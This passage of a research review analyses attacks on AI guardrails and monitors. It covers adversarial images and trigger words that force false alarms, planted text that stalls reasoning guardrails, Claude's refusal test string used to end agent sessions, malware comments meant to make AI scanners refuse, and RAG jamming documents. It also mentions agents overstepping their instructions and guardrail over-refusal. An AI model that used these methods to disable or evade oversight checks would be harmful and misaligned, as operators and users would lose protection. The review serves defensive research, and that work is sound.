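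Shi and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision and three other open guardrails on user requests that the attacker had not seen. Changing each colour value in an image by at most 16 steps out of 255 made the guardrails block between 76% and 86% of the requests. Ordinary image processing gave only modest protection. With a smaller alteration, Llama Guard 3 Vision blocked 78% of requests, compared with 71% after JPEG compression and 61% after smoothing.

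The pictures succeeded less than 4% of the time against guardrails other than the one they were made for. Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences in the components that the guardrails use to process images. They point out that an attacker who runs a competing service might welcome this, since the pictures would rarely trigger his own guardrail. For most attackers it is a serious limitation, because they must know which guardrail a service uses and obtain its weights. A provider with a private guardrail is therefore safer from this attack.

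The attacker could also choose which category of violation was reported. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, attempts to have a harmless picture classified under violent crimes succeeded about 80% of the time, and attempts for sex-related crimes succeeded about as often. This is another reason to take forced false alarms seriously, even where a crash would be easier to cause. If a provider suspends accounts after repeated violations, false alarms, unlike a crash, could leave the victim without the account and with a record of submitting criminal material.

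A guardrail that ignores images would be immune to false alarms forced through them, but it would also miss harmful requests hidden in them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports the same trade-off, finding that a guardrail that also reads images catches harmful requests that would otherwise be missed but refuses more harmless ones.

### Words that often appear in attacks

Guardrails make similar mistakes without an attacker. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) uses the term over-defence for a detector's tendency to flag harmless sentences because they contain words common in prompt injections. A programmer who asks whether he can ignore a warning in his code may set off a detector that has learned to associate "ignore" with attacks.

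To measure this, they built a test set called NotInject. They looked for words that rank much higher in collections of attacks than in ordinary requests, and three people with security expertise helped narrow the list. A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, split equally between those containing one, two and three of these words. The last column of the table comes from separate collections of real attacks.

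| Detector | NotInject sentences blocked | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked to classify | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

Prompt Guard caught nearly every unaltered injection in Hackett and colleagues' tests, but it blocked 336 of the 339 harmless sentences here, so its detection rate is little evidence that it can tell injections from harmless text. Llama Guard 3 blocked only one of the harmless sentences, but it also let through most of the attacks. Meta designed it to recognise harmful content, and an injection can contain none.

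Li and Liu trained their own detector, InjecGuard, on extra harmless sentences containing words that an earlier version had wrongly flagged. Without those sentences, it wrongly blocked 36% of the NotInject test set and caught 76% of attacks, so the training removed most of the false alarms without reducing detection. The result somewhat overstates the improvement, because the same language model wrote the extra sentences and the test set in much the same way.

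*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on the 113 sentences with three trigger words, then again with those words removed. Protect AI's detector blocked 54% of the sentences with the words and 24% without them. The rate for Prompt Guard 2, the successor to Meta's detector, fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. But Lakera Guard's rate fell only from 58.5% to 48%, so most of its false alarms must have another cause, perhaps the subject matter.

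Lakera's figures also conflict with the earlier test, in which it blocked 42 of 339 sentences. Even if all 42 had contained three trigger words, it would have blocked only 37% of the 113 sentences that did. Lakera may have changed its product between the tests, or the two teams may have configured it differently.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) found one false alarm from Llama Guard 3 and three from Llama Guard 4 on the same 113 sentences. These are good results, but Zhang and colleagues made Llama Guard 3 block nearly 99% of harmless requests. A low false alarm rate on a fixed test is no better than a low miss rate at predicting how a model will perform under deliberate attack. Nobody had designed the 113 sentences to defeat Llama Guard 4, so its resistance to forced false alarms is still unknown.

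### Raising the threshold under attack

An operator whose customers complain of being locked out may be tempted to raise the threshold. The guardrail would then miss more harmful requests, and how many more would depend on how far the attack moves the scores.

Suppose a guardrail scores requests on an open-ended scale, and the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and on 3 for harmful ones. If the guardrail blocks everything above 2, it has a false alarm rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 16%. An attacker then inserts text that adds 4 to the score of every request into some customers' templates. Those customers' harmless requests now centre on 4, and the guardrail blocks 97.7% of them.

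Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its centre. With the threshold at *t* and harmful requests centred on *μ*, the miss rate is Φ(*t* − *μ*). If the text adds *d* to the scores, the operator must raise the threshold by *d* to give the victims their old false alarm rate, and the miss rate becomes

Φ(*t* + *d* − *μ*)

| Threshold | Victims' harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
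|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 84% |
| 6 | 2.3% | 99.9% |

The operator can restore full service to the victims only by giving up practically the whole filter. The numbers are invented, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how far their texts moved the scores. In Lek and colleagues' results, the four false alarms from Llama Guard 3 and 4 had an average confidence of about 90%. This suggests that clearing even these accidental errors would take a very high threshold, though four sentences are a small sample.

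The dilemma arises because the same threshold applies to everybody, but only the victims' requests contain the text. If all requests contained it, and it raised every score equally, harmful requests would centre on 7 and a threshold of 6 would restore both original error rates. An operator who knows which customers are affected could set a separate threshold for them, but can usually find the text in their templates and delete it without letting more attacks through. Altered pictures are harder to remove because they may come from many unconnected users.

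Shi and colleagues worry that frustrated users will switch the guardrail off. An attacker could exploit this by forcing false alarms until the operator loosens the guardrail, then sending the harmful requests it used to block. If blocks suddenly increase, the operator should therefore check what the blocked requests have in common before changing the threshold.

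## Reasoning guardrails slowed by what they read

An agent has to wait for its guardrail's verdict before it acts, so a slow guardrail can deny service without raising any false alarms. If the guardrail takes twelve minutes to approve one step, the user will probably have given up. *From Shield to Target*, a June 2026 paper by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, reports delays of that length caused by text planted in material that agents read. The attack works on reasoning guardrails, which write an analysis before they decide.

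### The cost of a written analysis

A language model writes one token at a time, so a longer analysis takes longer and costs more. Classifier guardrails mostly avoid this because they read the input once and output a score or a single word. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one that outputs a single token, "allow" or "block", and finishes 90% of its checks within about 61 milliseconds.

Reasoning guardrails are slow even when nobody attacks them. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), one guardrail generated about 238 tokens per verdict and typically took 10 seconds, roughly 150 times as long as a guardrail that outputs only a label. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a much smaller gap, 0.66 seconds compared with 0.07.

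Zhou and colleagues explain that operators accept this because whether an action is harmful often depends on context, which fixed rules and simple classifiers handle badly. If an agent deletes a folder, the user may have asked for that, or the agent may be following an instruction in a file it read. The command is the same in both cases, and a permission check would pass both if the user is allowed to delete the folder. To tell them apart, a guardrail has to compare the user's request with what the agent has read and what it is about to do.

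This comparison puts text written by outsiders into the guardrail's input, often before every action. The attacker needs no access to the user's computer, the guardrail or its instructions, but has to wait for an agent to come across the text. The verdict doesn't matter to the attacker, because a guardrail that takes ten minutes to correctly allow an action still delays the user.

### From one open guardrail to seven other models

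Zhou and colleagues prepared their texts against TS-Guard-8B, a downloadable guardrail whose full output they could see. They then tried the texts on other models acting as guardrails, in agent scenarios from three public benchmarks. They compared how much each model wrote when analysing these texts with how much it wrote about harmless input of similar size. The table gives the range of results across the three benchmarks and two versions of the attack.

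| Model acting as guardrail | Length of analysis (normal = 1) |
|---|---|
| TS-Guard-8B | 40–50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40–63 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 13–34 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17–28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19–26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17–24 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15–24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18–24 |

The paper's introduction claims that the texts carried over to eight additional models, but the results cover only seven besides TS-Guard. It also says the number of tokens increased 13 to 63 times, but the lengths in these results are in characters.

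The three commercial models are small, and two date from 2024, so the results don't show how today's leading models would respond. Even so, the attack carried over well to models whose weights the researchers didn't have.

A ratio also doesn't show how long the guardrail runs. Qwen3.5-9B normally wrote about 20,000 characters per check, roughly as much as GPT-4o-mini wrote in its worst case under attack. Qwen3.5-9B's longest analysis under attack had more than 520,000 characters.

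On Claude 3.5 Haiku, six earlier methods of slowing language models lengthened the analysis by at most 1.2 times, compared with 27.7 times for the new texts. The earlier methods were designed for models that answer users, and they had little effect on a guardrail instructed to judge an action. Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on only this model and had to reconstruct parts of two of them, but neither limitation is likely to explain so large a gap.

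### Typical delays and peaks

The researchers next attacked guardrails in four working agent systems. They report peak increases in delay of 36.3, 148, 131 and 18, but the first and last figures are increases in tokens.

| System | Agents' work | Typical increase | Peak increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Programming | 5.5–25.9 times the tokens | 36.3 times the tokens |
| LangGraph | Several agents cooperating | 1.6–10.3 times the delay | 148 times the delay |
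| BrowserGym | Online shopping | 27.6 times the delay | 131 times the delay |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 14.4 times the delay, 18.4 times the tokens | No separate peak |

The slowest check in LangGraph took 731 seconds instead of about five. It occurred when the text was in messages between agents, which made the average delay eight times normal. If that average covers one check for each of the test's 25 tasks, the other 24 checks took just over twice as long as usual on average, so most users would have noticed little delay. Text in the user's own instructions raised the average delay to only 1.6 times normal.

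The BrowserGym peak is for a whole task, in which an agent went through the checkout of a test shop. The task's 15 checks took 1,311 seconds, or about 87 seconds each. The paper describes this as a single check lasting 21 minutes, but its own step count contradicts that. A normal check took 1.28 seconds on average, so the checks on this task were nearly 70 times slower. The rest of the 131-fold increase probably comes from the attacked agent taking more steps.

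OpenHands has the agent's own model rate the risk of each action as it proposes it, instead of using a separate guardrail. Each rating normally takes about 84 tokens of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues report that a planted text could raise the time spent on these ratings from 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes per task. The higher figure appears to be calculated, not measured, because 138 seconds is 15 actions at the normal 9.2 seconds each, and multiplying it by the average token increase of 25.9 gives 59.6 minutes. The calculation overstates the delay if part of the 9.2 seconds is spent writing the action itself. The sample size is also unclear, because the paper describes 20 programming tasks but its summary of results lists three for each place where the text was planted.

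Programming agents are still an attractive target because the text can stay in a project's files. It may slow every later session in which an agent reads it, including other developers' sessions, until someone removes it.

### One slow check in a shared queue

Several agents may share one guardrail. Suppose it handles checks one at a time, and each normally takes 2 seconds. A check slowed by a factor of 148 takes 296 seconds, and every check behind it has to wait, which is called head-of-line blocking. If a new check arrives every 4 seconds, 74 are waiting when the slow one finishes. Clearing them takes almost another five minutes, because more keep arriving.

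Averages over a longer period show why the peaks matter so much. Sundaresan (2026), in *Clairvoyant*, applies a standard formula from queueing theory to language models that serve one request at a time. If requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, *S* is the time one takes and ρ is the share of time that the server is busy, then

average wait = λ × (average of *S*²) / [2(1 − ρ)]

The wait depends on the square of the time a check takes, so one very slow check lengthens the wait far more than many slightly slow ones. The table assumes the same guardrail, an average of one request every 4 seconds, and one slowed check in every 1,000.

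| Time taken by the slow check | Average wait before a check starts |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds (no attack) | 1.0 seconds |
| 20 seconds (10 times normal) | 1.1 seconds |
| 30 seconds (15 times normal) | 1.2 seconds |
| 296 seconds (148 times normal) | 27 seconds |

At this frequency, the average delays measured in LangGraph would barely affect other agents, while the peak would make everyone wait.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on a LangGraph system in which four worker agents shared one guardrail that handled checks one at a time. One worker that had read a planted text occupied the guardrail for more than 12 minutes. The system's throughput fell by 23.3%, and the unaffected workers waited between 113 and 146 seconds. The slowdown was serious but well short of the abstract's "paralyzing the entire system". The paper does not explain why the waits were so much shorter than 12 minutes.

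Large services usually avoid this kind of queue through continuous batching. The server processes many requests together, one token at a time, and admits a new one whenever another finishes, so a long analysis occupies only one place in the batch. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested a server on which between half and three quarters of the requests were attacks that produced very long outputs. Ordinary users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. This protection depends on the server having spare memory. Requests in a batch also slow each other down. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), one request with a very long input raised a short request's time per token by 38%, and two raised it by 80%.

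Batching would therefore have prevented most of the harm to the other workers in the LangGraph test, but it wouldn't have helped the worker that read the text. Sundaresan points out that batching needs tens of gigabytes of graphics memory, so small machines often serve one request at a time. A company that runs its own guardrail on such a machine is more exposed to these queues than a customer of a large cloud service.

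An operator could also give each agent a separate queue, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this. Separate machines would confine the delay to agents that read the text, but would require more hardware. In another LangGraph arrangement, three specialist agents had independent guardrail checks, but one planted document reached all three and lengthened each check.

Separate queues on shared hardware protect less. According to *Token Latency Fairness* (2026), under two schemes for sharing a server fairly, one heavy client could still make another wait up to ten times as long for the first token. Sundaresan's own remedy is to serve the requests with the shortest predicted answers first, which cut the median delay for short requests by 70% to 76% on a busy machine. But it predicts length from the wording of the prompt and cannot interrupt an answer once it has started. A planted text that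 causes an unexpectedly long analysis could therefore be served early and hold up the requests behind it. Sundaresan tested the remedy only with ordinary requests.

### A filter, a time limit and a stronger model

An operator might try to remove the planted text before the guardrail reads it. Zhou and colleagues ran their texts through the second version of Protect AI's injection detector, which estimated a less than 0.1% chance that they were injections. They argue that keyword lists and filters for garbled text would also fail because the texts are fluent, but they report results only for this detector. They also did not retrain the detector on such texts to see whether it could learn to recognise them.

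A time or token limit stops the analysis without a verdict, so the operator has to choose between failing open and failing closed. The BrowserGym test covered both options with a 30-second limit on ten shopping tasks.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Average delay per step | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds | 0 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds | 5 |
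| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds | 17 |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds | 34 |

When timeouts led to a block, the agents lost 34 of their 55 actions. When timeouts led to approval, one agent went through the checkout with 10 of its 11 checks unfinished and submitted a payment that no guardrail had reviewed. The payment was part of the assigned task, so it did no harm, but a payment prompted by a planted instruction could have gone through in the same way. In LangGraph, a guardrail that ran out of tokens let through malicious content that it would normally have blocked, though the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

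Each attacked condition differs from the normal one by only one or two completed tasks, too few to mean much. With a 30-second limit, the average delay should not reach 57.5 seconds per step unless it includes more than a single check, such as retries.

A time limit on the guardrail helps the other agents in the queue. In the calculation above, cutting off the slow check at 30 seconds reduces the average wait from 27 seconds to 1.2, almost what it was before the attack. The limit has to stop the guardrail's computation, not just the agent's wait, because a guardrail that keeps writing after the agent has given up still holds up the queue. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whether the limit fails open or closed, which is roughly true for the agent that read the text but overlooks the benefit to the others.

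The operator can also choose differently for different actions. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes that a timeout should block high-risk actions but may let low-risk ones proceed with a record for later review. After repeated timeouts, the whole system would switch to a restricted mode. Under this design, the shopping agent could have kept searching for products but not paid for them. The paper reports no measurements of the design, and an attacker could still block the high-risk actions. Operators need a fallback like this anyway, because a guardrail can fail to give a usable verdict even without an attack.

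The BrowserGym test had no timeouts when there was no attack, so an operator who sees several in a row has good reason to inspect what the agent has just read. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) presents a method that tries to detect runaway reasoning earlier, from patterns inside the model, and interrupt it. An interrupted guardrail would still need a way to reach a verdict.

Using a more capable model may lengthen the delay, according to Zhou and colleagues, because such models follow the structure of the planted text more faithfully. Their evidence is mixed. On the shopping site, the same text multiplied the delay by 27.6 with GPT-4o-mini, 6.9 with DeepSeek-R1 and 2.8 with Qwen3.5-9B, although they had prepared it against Qwen. DeepSeek-R1 is a much stronger reasoner than GPT-4o-mini, yet its ratio was smaller. That might be because its normal analysis takes longer, in which case it could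 still have taken more time than GPT-4o-mini, but the paper doesn't give the times needed to check.

### Checks that the text cannot lengthen

The OSWorld test provides the best evidence for a defence, training the guardrail to write briefly, although Zhou and colleagues do not list it among their mitigations. The guardrail in that test, ShieldAgent, is a small model trained to write a short analysis and stop, using about 170 tokens per check. The researchers got the 18-fold increase by forcing it to keep writing past the point where it would have stopped. An attacker who can only plant text cannot do this, and the researchers' own threat model rules out changing how the guardrail runs. They acknowledge that the training made ShieldAgent resistant to planted text, but give no figure for the effect of planted text without forced continuation.

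A guardrail that outputs only a label goes further, because its answer has a fixed length. Longer inputs still take somewhat longer to read, but an attacker can no longer use a short text to trigger a huge analysis. Researchers disagree about whether this reduces accuracy. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small label-only model matched reasoning guardrails at about a hundredth of the cost. It also found that having a reasoning guardrail write its analysis again changed the verdict on only about 5% of inputs, so the analysis seems to have contributed little.

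*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) is less favourable to guardrails that output only a label. Llama Guard 3, one such guardrail, scored about eight points lower on F1 than one that does most of its reasoning in internal states, without writing it out. The latter was about as accurate as a guardrail that wrote a full analysis, and used about 13 tokens per check instead of 282. Llama Guard 3 is an older model with different training, which may account for some of its deficit. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* made a fairer comparison by training label-only and reasoning guardrails on the same base model.

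Both papers tested whether guardrails recognise harmful prompts and answers. Neither result shows that a short check can judge an agent's actions. Context matters most in that task, and Zhou and colleagues consider written reasoning necessary for it.

Another defence keeps outsiders' text away from the guardrail. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer for the company's programming agent. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files, web pages or command results that the agent has read. Simple rules first approve routine actions such as reading files. For the rest, the reviewer gives a one-token verdict and writes its reasoning only if that verdict is to block.

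Zhou and colleagues say that Claude Code's auto mode, like OpenHands, uses one model both to act and to rate the risk. Anthropic's account contradicts this, so the OpenHands results do not apply directly to auto mode.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless ones, so only about one in twelve went on to the slower second stage. The second stage cut false alarms to 0.4%, but it also approved some dangerous actions that the first had caught. This raised the miss rate on 52 real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions from 6.6% to 17%. An operator could avoid the written reasoning by keeping only the first stage, but would then get about 20 times as many false alarms.

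The reviewer also loses context because it doesn't see the agent's messages or the material the agent has read. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this because withholding that material helps the reviewer resist planted instructions. It also found that including the material made the reviewer worse at catching the agent overstepping. Withholding it should also keep planted text from lengthening the review, unless the agent copies that text into an action. Anthropic reports no test of this, and the agent itself still has to read the text.

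## Claude's refusal test string and malware that provokes refusals

Zhang and colleagues needed a computer search to find text that makes Llama Guard block harmless requests. Until about May 2026, Anthropic's documentation included a line of text that had much the same effect on Claude.

### A line meant for testing software

Since Claude 4, Anthropic's classifiers can stop an answer while Claude is still writing it. The program that sent the request then receives the unfinished answer and the code "refusal", with no explanation to show the user. In its documentation, Anthropic tells developers to detect the code and write their own message. To let them check that this worked, Anthropic provided a test string, a long fixed sequence of characters that made Claude refuse. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that developers could use it to test how their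 software handled a half-finished answer, without writing a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules.

The string also worked when someone other than the developer supplied it. A program typically sends Claude one request that combines the user's message, the earlier conversation and any web pages or documents it has fetched. Anthropic's interface could not distinguish a developer's test from a string that a stranger had added to a web page. A separate setting in the request would have avoided this, because only the developer's code controls such settings.

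One copy of the string could also cause repeated refusals, because chat programs usually resend the stored conversation, including the string, with each new message. Anthropic's documentation warned that refusals would continue until the developer removed or changed the refused part of the conversation. Anyone in a shared chat could disable it for the others. Frichette adds that a customer could use the string in their own session to escape an automated compliance check.

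Frichette calls this an integration risk rather than a vulnerability in Claude, because it arises when developers put untrusted text into prompts without safeguards. That description is generous to Anthropic, since many assistants are built to read untrusted text and the documentation's advice on refusals did not mention that outsiders might plant the string.

### A blog, a talk page and a patch

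Some website owners welcomed this weakness. Aphyr, a blogger tired of spam written by language models, put the string on every page of his site so that Claude would end any conversation in which it read one. The string was less reliable than Frichette's description suggests. Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so Aphyr expected to wait a few days for results. In his tests, Claude also ignored the string unless it was formatted in a particular way. Even when the string worked, it also stopped honest readers from using Claude to summarise a page, and it did not stop spammers who used other models.

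In March 2026 somebody posted the string on the Wikipedia talk page of tom, an agent built on Claude, and wrote that it was "time to test the claude killswitch". *The Refusal String Attack*, the only account of this cited here, is signed by the agent itself. The session failed whenever tom's scheduled task fetched the page, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The logs contained usage policy violations but no errors, so tom seemed to be doing something wrong. The agent and its operator, Bryan, therefore removed its Wikipedia task first, but sessions kept failing, probably because the string was already in the stored history. Bryan eventually cleared the history and changed the code to replace the string before Claude could read it.

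The agent compares the string to EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus programs deliberately flag so that users can test them. People usually run EICAR on their own computers, but here a stranger decided when to run the test.

According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer triggers the refusal. But Claude still refuses some requests because of what they contain. Olejnik points out in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that ordinary safety-related keywords might also provoke refusals, though less predictably, because the result depends on the provider's policy and the context.

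### Forbidden text at the top of a malicious file

On 8 June 2026, attackers uploaded malicious versions of six bioinformatics packages to PyPI, the public repository that Python programmers download code from. *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, a report by the software security company Socket, lists these among 23 newly found malicious package versions. The malware steals passwords, cloud keys and other credentials from programmers' computers and the systems that build their software.

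The malware's main file begins with a long comment, text that a computer skips when it runs a program. Socket found fake system instructions in the comment, along with content that could trigger a language model's safety policies. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) describes this content as weapons language. The attackers lose almost nothing by adding it, because the malware runs as it would without the comment.

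Its effect on scanners is much less certain. Socket writes that the comment "appears designed" for analysis by AI and can cause refusals in weakly built systems, but it reports no test on any scanner. The report shows Socket's own AI scanner correctly analysing one of the packages, but that package did not include the file with the comment, so the example is not evidence either way on whether the comment works. WinBuzzer also cautions against treating the text as proof that AI scanners failed.

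Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that the company quarantined all six packages within 30 minutes of publication. This is the company's own figure, and it sells protection against such packages. The attackers uploaded them with a JavaScript tool, where Python programmers normally use Python ones. Endor Labs considers this an immediate red flag, and no comment inside a file can hide it. Socket likewise expects conventional checks to keep working, such as searches for known patterns and tests for the randomness typical of scrambled code.

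A model might also miss the malware without refusing. If a scanner saves money by giving the model only the first part of each file, a long comment can fill that part, and the model will judge the comment instead of the program.

### When a refusal counts as "nothing found"

Asking whether a file is malicious is harmless, even if the file contains text about weapons, so a guardrail that blocks the request has raised a false alarm. If the scanner's code checks the model's answer for the word "malicious", it won't find the word in a refusal and may let malware through.

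Olejnik describes a worse case, in which the model also chooses which checks to run. If it stops at the first step, no checks run and nobody collects evidence, yet the record can look like a completed assessment. The staff investigating the break-in at Hugging Face could see that models had refused to help them, but when a scanner runs unattended, there may be nobody to notice a refusal.

Software can also fail to recognise a refusal. Anthropic's documentation as of September 2025 listed three forms of refusal. A classifier's refusal carries the "refusal" code, a request that fails an input check produces an error, and the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. A program that checks only for the code will treat "I can't help with this file" as a normal answer.

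Let *r* be the chance that the model refuses to analyse a malicious file, and *m* its miss rate on the malicious files it does analyse. If the scanner passes every refused file, its miss rate is

*r* + (1 − *r*)*m*

If *m* = 5% and the model never refuses, the scanner misses 5% of malicious files. If provoking text makes the model refuse 80% of malicious files, the scanner misses 81%.

The table compares three ways of handling refusals, using invented numbers. Of 100,000 files, 100 are malicious and contain the text that provokes refusals. The model refuses 80 of these and about 100 of the harmless files. The second analyser misses 20% of malicious files and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones.

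| Treatment of refused files | Malicious files missed (of 100) | Refused harmless files blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 81 | 0 |
| Block | 1 | 100 |
| Send to a second analyser | 17 | 2 |

Passing refused files means failing open, which rewards attackers for provoking refusals. Blocking them allows denial of service, since someone could get the text that provokes refusals into a rival's harmless package, perhaps by suggesting a change to its documentation. The second analyser handles both problems reasonably well, even though it misses four times as large a share of malware as the first.

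### Documents that jam a search assistant

A refusal is harder to treat as an error if it looks like ignorance. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for the documents closest to a question and a language model answers from them. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that one added document could stop such a system from answering a particular question. The paper calls the document a blocker and the attack jamming. A restaurant owner might use a blocker to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary, or an employee might use one to hide customers' complaints from a manager.

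The attacker can add one document and keep editing it, but cannot change anyone else's. He knows the exact question and can see the system's answers, but doesn't know which model it uses. The study used 100 questions from each of two public datasets, one based on Wikipedia and the other on web pages. The search found the blocker more than 97% of the time, usually along with four ordinary documents, and never for an unrelated question.

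On six small open models, blockers stopped between 28% and 73% of the answers that the system would otherwise have given. Blockers made for these models stopped only 0% to 13% on larger models. When Shafran and colleagues made blockers specifically for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, they stopped answers to one, three and three out of ten questions, respectively. Companies have long since replaced all of these models, so the results don't tell us how often the attack would work today.

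The paper also claims that models with higher safety scores are more vulnerable to jamming. Llama 2 7B, which one benchmark rated the most trustworthy and least toxic, was the easiest to jam. But that comparison covers only three models, and some other safety benchmarks ranked them differently. The researchers designed some blockers to trigger a safety refusal and others to make the system say it lacked information. Averaged over all models and set-ups, the two kinds succeeded 51% and 50% of the time. With both kinds, many of the jammed answers said "I don't know", so safety training probably explains only part of the effect.

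An "I don't know" gives the user nothing to check, and may be the correct answer if the collection lacks the information, so the operator has to look for the blocker. This was easy in 2024 because the blockers were mostly gibberish. On a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, they averaged 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. Rewording the user's question also cut the attack's success rate to 16% or less, but the system then failed to answer between 5% and 14% of questions for unrelated reasons. The researchers expect that an attacker could write more natural blockers that avoid detection by this measure.

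They also tested StruQ, a way of training a model to ignore instructions in the documents it reads. In eight of nine comparisons, blockers worked more often on the models with this training. Each comparison used only 20 questions, so some of the increases may be due to chance, but StruQ's failure to stop the blockers makes sense because they, like Claude's test string, contained no instructions. Another kind of training, SecAlign, lowered the blockers' success rate to between 5% and 20%.

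### What to do with a refused file

A program first has to detect the refusal by checking for all the forms it can take. Nobody can list every way a model might decline, so a scanner is safer if it requires a verdict in a fixed format and treats any other reply as a failure. Olejnik recommends marking a stopped check "assessment incomplete" and retrying it another way. Frichette suggests raising an alert when refusals suddenly increase, which might have saved tom's operator some of the twelve hours.

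The program should then isolate the text that caused the refusal. If it splits a file into parts and analyses each in a fresh conversation, a comment about weapons can stop the analysis of one part, but the model can still analyse the rest. A scanner can also remove comments before sending the code to the model, as long as it keeps the original for other checks, because malware can hide data in a comment and read it back later. In a stored chat, the program isolates the text by deleting the refused message. Olejnik also advises keeping files in a batch separate so that one refusal doesn't end the run.

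Finding and replacing a known string, as Bryan did, works perfectly against that string but does little against text about weapons, which attackers can keep rewording.

The second analyser needs to fail for different reasons from the first. Another model from the same provider may have the same filter, and a rival's model may also refuse anything about weapons. The pattern searches and randomness tests that Socket mentions cannot refuse, and neither can a program that runs the file in a sealed environment and records what it does. The second analyser could also be a locally run model with weaker restrictions. If refusals are rare, a person can read the remaining files. In the example above, that would be 180 files out of 100,000, though an attacker could increase the number by uploading many harmless files containing text that provokes refusals.

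### A refusal as a clue

Of those 180 refused files, 80 (44%) are malicious, compared with 0.1% of all files. Provoking refusals would therefore make the attackers' malware easier to detect with a scanner that records them. The malicious share would be lower for bioinformatics packages if the model's biology filter often refused harmless ones. If it refused 5% of harmless files, about 1.6% of refused files would be malicious, which is still 16 times the base rate.

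Refusals may also help defenders find flaws in legitimate software. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described what it calls Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery in *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*. CrowdStrike reports that guardrails meant to keep models from helping attackers can point to problems that defenders can interpret and act on. For example, if a model explains hundreds of functions in a program but refuses to discuss one, that function may contain an exploitable flaw, and a programmer should look at it.

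Such a refusal is only a lead, because the wording of the request may have caused it. Cloudflare, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. The model lacked the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models, but still resisted some legitimate requests for security research. A defender could ask about the suspicious function again in neutral words, and ask about a few similar functions in the original words. If the model still refuses the suspicious function but answers about the others, the code is the more likely cause. Attackers can run the same comparison on any program whose code is public, so a defender who gets a consistent refusal should investigate it promptly.

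## AuthorizationPairs, a test of whether guardrails follow permissions

Much of what an agent does at work looks harmless regardless of who asks for it, and the only doubt is whether it is permitted. A refund, for example, is routine if the shop has approved it but may be theft if nobody has. Bhattarai and Vu point out that the difference depends on facts outside the request. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives guardrails those facts and tests whether their verdicts follow them. Its benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, comes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

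### One refund, allowed and forbidden

One test request is a $75 refund to the original card for a return the shop has accepted. Leah's $100 delegation is active and covers the refund, so the guardrail should allow it. If the shop had revoked the delegation an hour earlier, the guardrail should block it, even though the amount, card and reason would be the same.

The benchmark has 50 scenarios of this kind, from payments, clinical records, software releases, research and office documents. Each combines one operation and one policy with four versions of the evidence, two in which the operation is permitted and two in which it is forbidden. The versions differ in what a grant covers, whether it is still in force or who issued it, and some add irrelevant facts. If the guardrail answers "allow", a program carries out the operation on simulated accounts and records, and a separate check confirms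 the result.

A guardrail that checks only the operation gets two of the four versions right on average, because the operation is the same in all four. If it allows the operation with probability *a*, it gets on average 2*a* of the lawful versions right and 2(1 − *a*) of the forbidden ones, which add up to two for any *a*.

Jing and colleagues drafted the scenarios with AI assistance. Three people with security experience then labelled all 200 versions independently. They agreed on 186 and settled the rest by discussion. None of the three works in medicine, law or finance, where a professional might read some of the policies differently. Ten scenarios were used for trial runs, and the other 40 supplied the 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests in this table.

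| Guardrail | Lawful requests allowed (of 80) | Forbidden requests allowed (of 80) | No usable verdict (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65 | 6 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 72 | 14 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 69 | 17 | 0 |
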